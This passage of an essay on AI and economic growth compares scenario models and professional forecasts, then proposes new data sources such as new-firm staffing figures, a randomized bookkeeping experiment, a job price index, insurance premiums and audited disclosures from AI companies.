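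Even the extreme scenario is far from full automation. In it, AI does about half of today's cognitive work in 2030, and the model leaves out advances in robots. The model also assumes that faster research makes human workers more productive but does not let AI do more tasks, so it cannot produce the software feedback loop behind many versions of the sudden view. If AI does improve itself rapidly, growth could exceed 15%.

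The model's result also differs from that of the interest-rate formula. In the extreme scenario, the return on capital rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%, even though the economy grows by 15% a year. Korinek and colleagues assume how much extra capital becomes available as returns rise, rather than modeling the saving decisions that drive Chow and colleagues' result. A forecaster using both models would have no clear idea what interest rate to expect.

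Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The median answers imply an economy close to the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it.

Professional forecasts vary even more. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. The lowest is 0.07 percentage points, from Acemoglu, and the highest is 30, from a model Erdil developed with Epoch AI. Ten of the fourteen are at or below 1.5 points. Several of those ten use versions of Acemoglu's method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent forecasts would be.

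Erdil's model is a useful benchmark, although he does not personally expect US growth to average 30% a year over the next ten years. In the model, growth may pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The extreme scenario gives 15% at the same point. If either figure is roughly right, a gradual approach to full automation would be obvious in GDP long before it was complete, so the absence of such growth means that full automation is either far off or will arrive quickly.

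### Data that nobody collects yet

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a free platform in June with regularly updated figures on jobs, growth and AI adoption. The measures that would best distinguish the four views are harder to find, but governments, researchers and AI companies could produce most of them within a year or two.

The most useful indicator would come from a register of new firms. Tax authorities already hold records of revenue and payroll, so they would mainly need to add spending on AI and on contractors. Statisticians could then publish staff per unit of output for each year's new firms, by industry. The figures should include firms that fail, since a few successful start-ups with tiny staffs could otherwise distort them.

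An experiment could separate slow adoption from lack of ability more directly. Researchers might recruit 200 bookkeeping firms and give half of them, chosen at random, the best available AI for free, along with engineers to install it, training for their staff and insurance against its mistakes. If these firms needed far fewer hours per tax return than the others after a year, that would mean obstacles to adoption had been holding AI back, while little difference would mean the AI was not yet good enough. AI companies already send engineers to some customers, but they choose which ones, so their success stories are poor evidence about other firms.

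A price index for whole jobs would also help. Every three months, researchers could order the same set of jobs from AI services and from people, have clients judge the results without knowing who produced them, and divide the cost of an accepted AI job by the human price. A rough estimate from Remote Labor Index results, assuming the AI always used its full computing budget, shows this ratio falling from about 1.5 for Fable 5 in July to 0.6 for Fable 5.2 in November. A proper index would also include the client's time, and jobs in which the client changes the brief halfway through.

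Published insurance premiums for AI work that no person has checked could provide a running estimate of the AI's reliability. If an undetected error in a tax return costs $1,500 and 1% of returns contain one, an insurer needs to charge at least $15 per return to cover its losses. At an error rate of 0.1%, it needs to charge only $1.50. These premiums would be harder to dismiss as marketing than a company's claims about its own AI, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates the error rate.

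The important data for testing the sudden view are held by AI companies. The companies could report how much of their computing power goes to their own research, how much of that research AI does without human help, and when they first used each model internally. An outside auditor would have to check the figures, because companies often prefer to keep the most informative ones secret. A growing delay between internal use and public release would be a sign that revenue had become a worse guide to AI's abilities.

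Governments could also make financial prices more informative by selling a bond that pays out only if GDP has grown by more than 10% in some year before 2036. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the ratio of the prices of two assets that pay on the same date does not depend on the chance that money will be worthless by then. Comparing the new bond's price with that of an ordinary inflation-linked bond would therefore separate expectations of fast growth from expectations of extinction. The price would still understate the chance of fast growth, because a payment is worth less to people who expect to be rich when they receive it.
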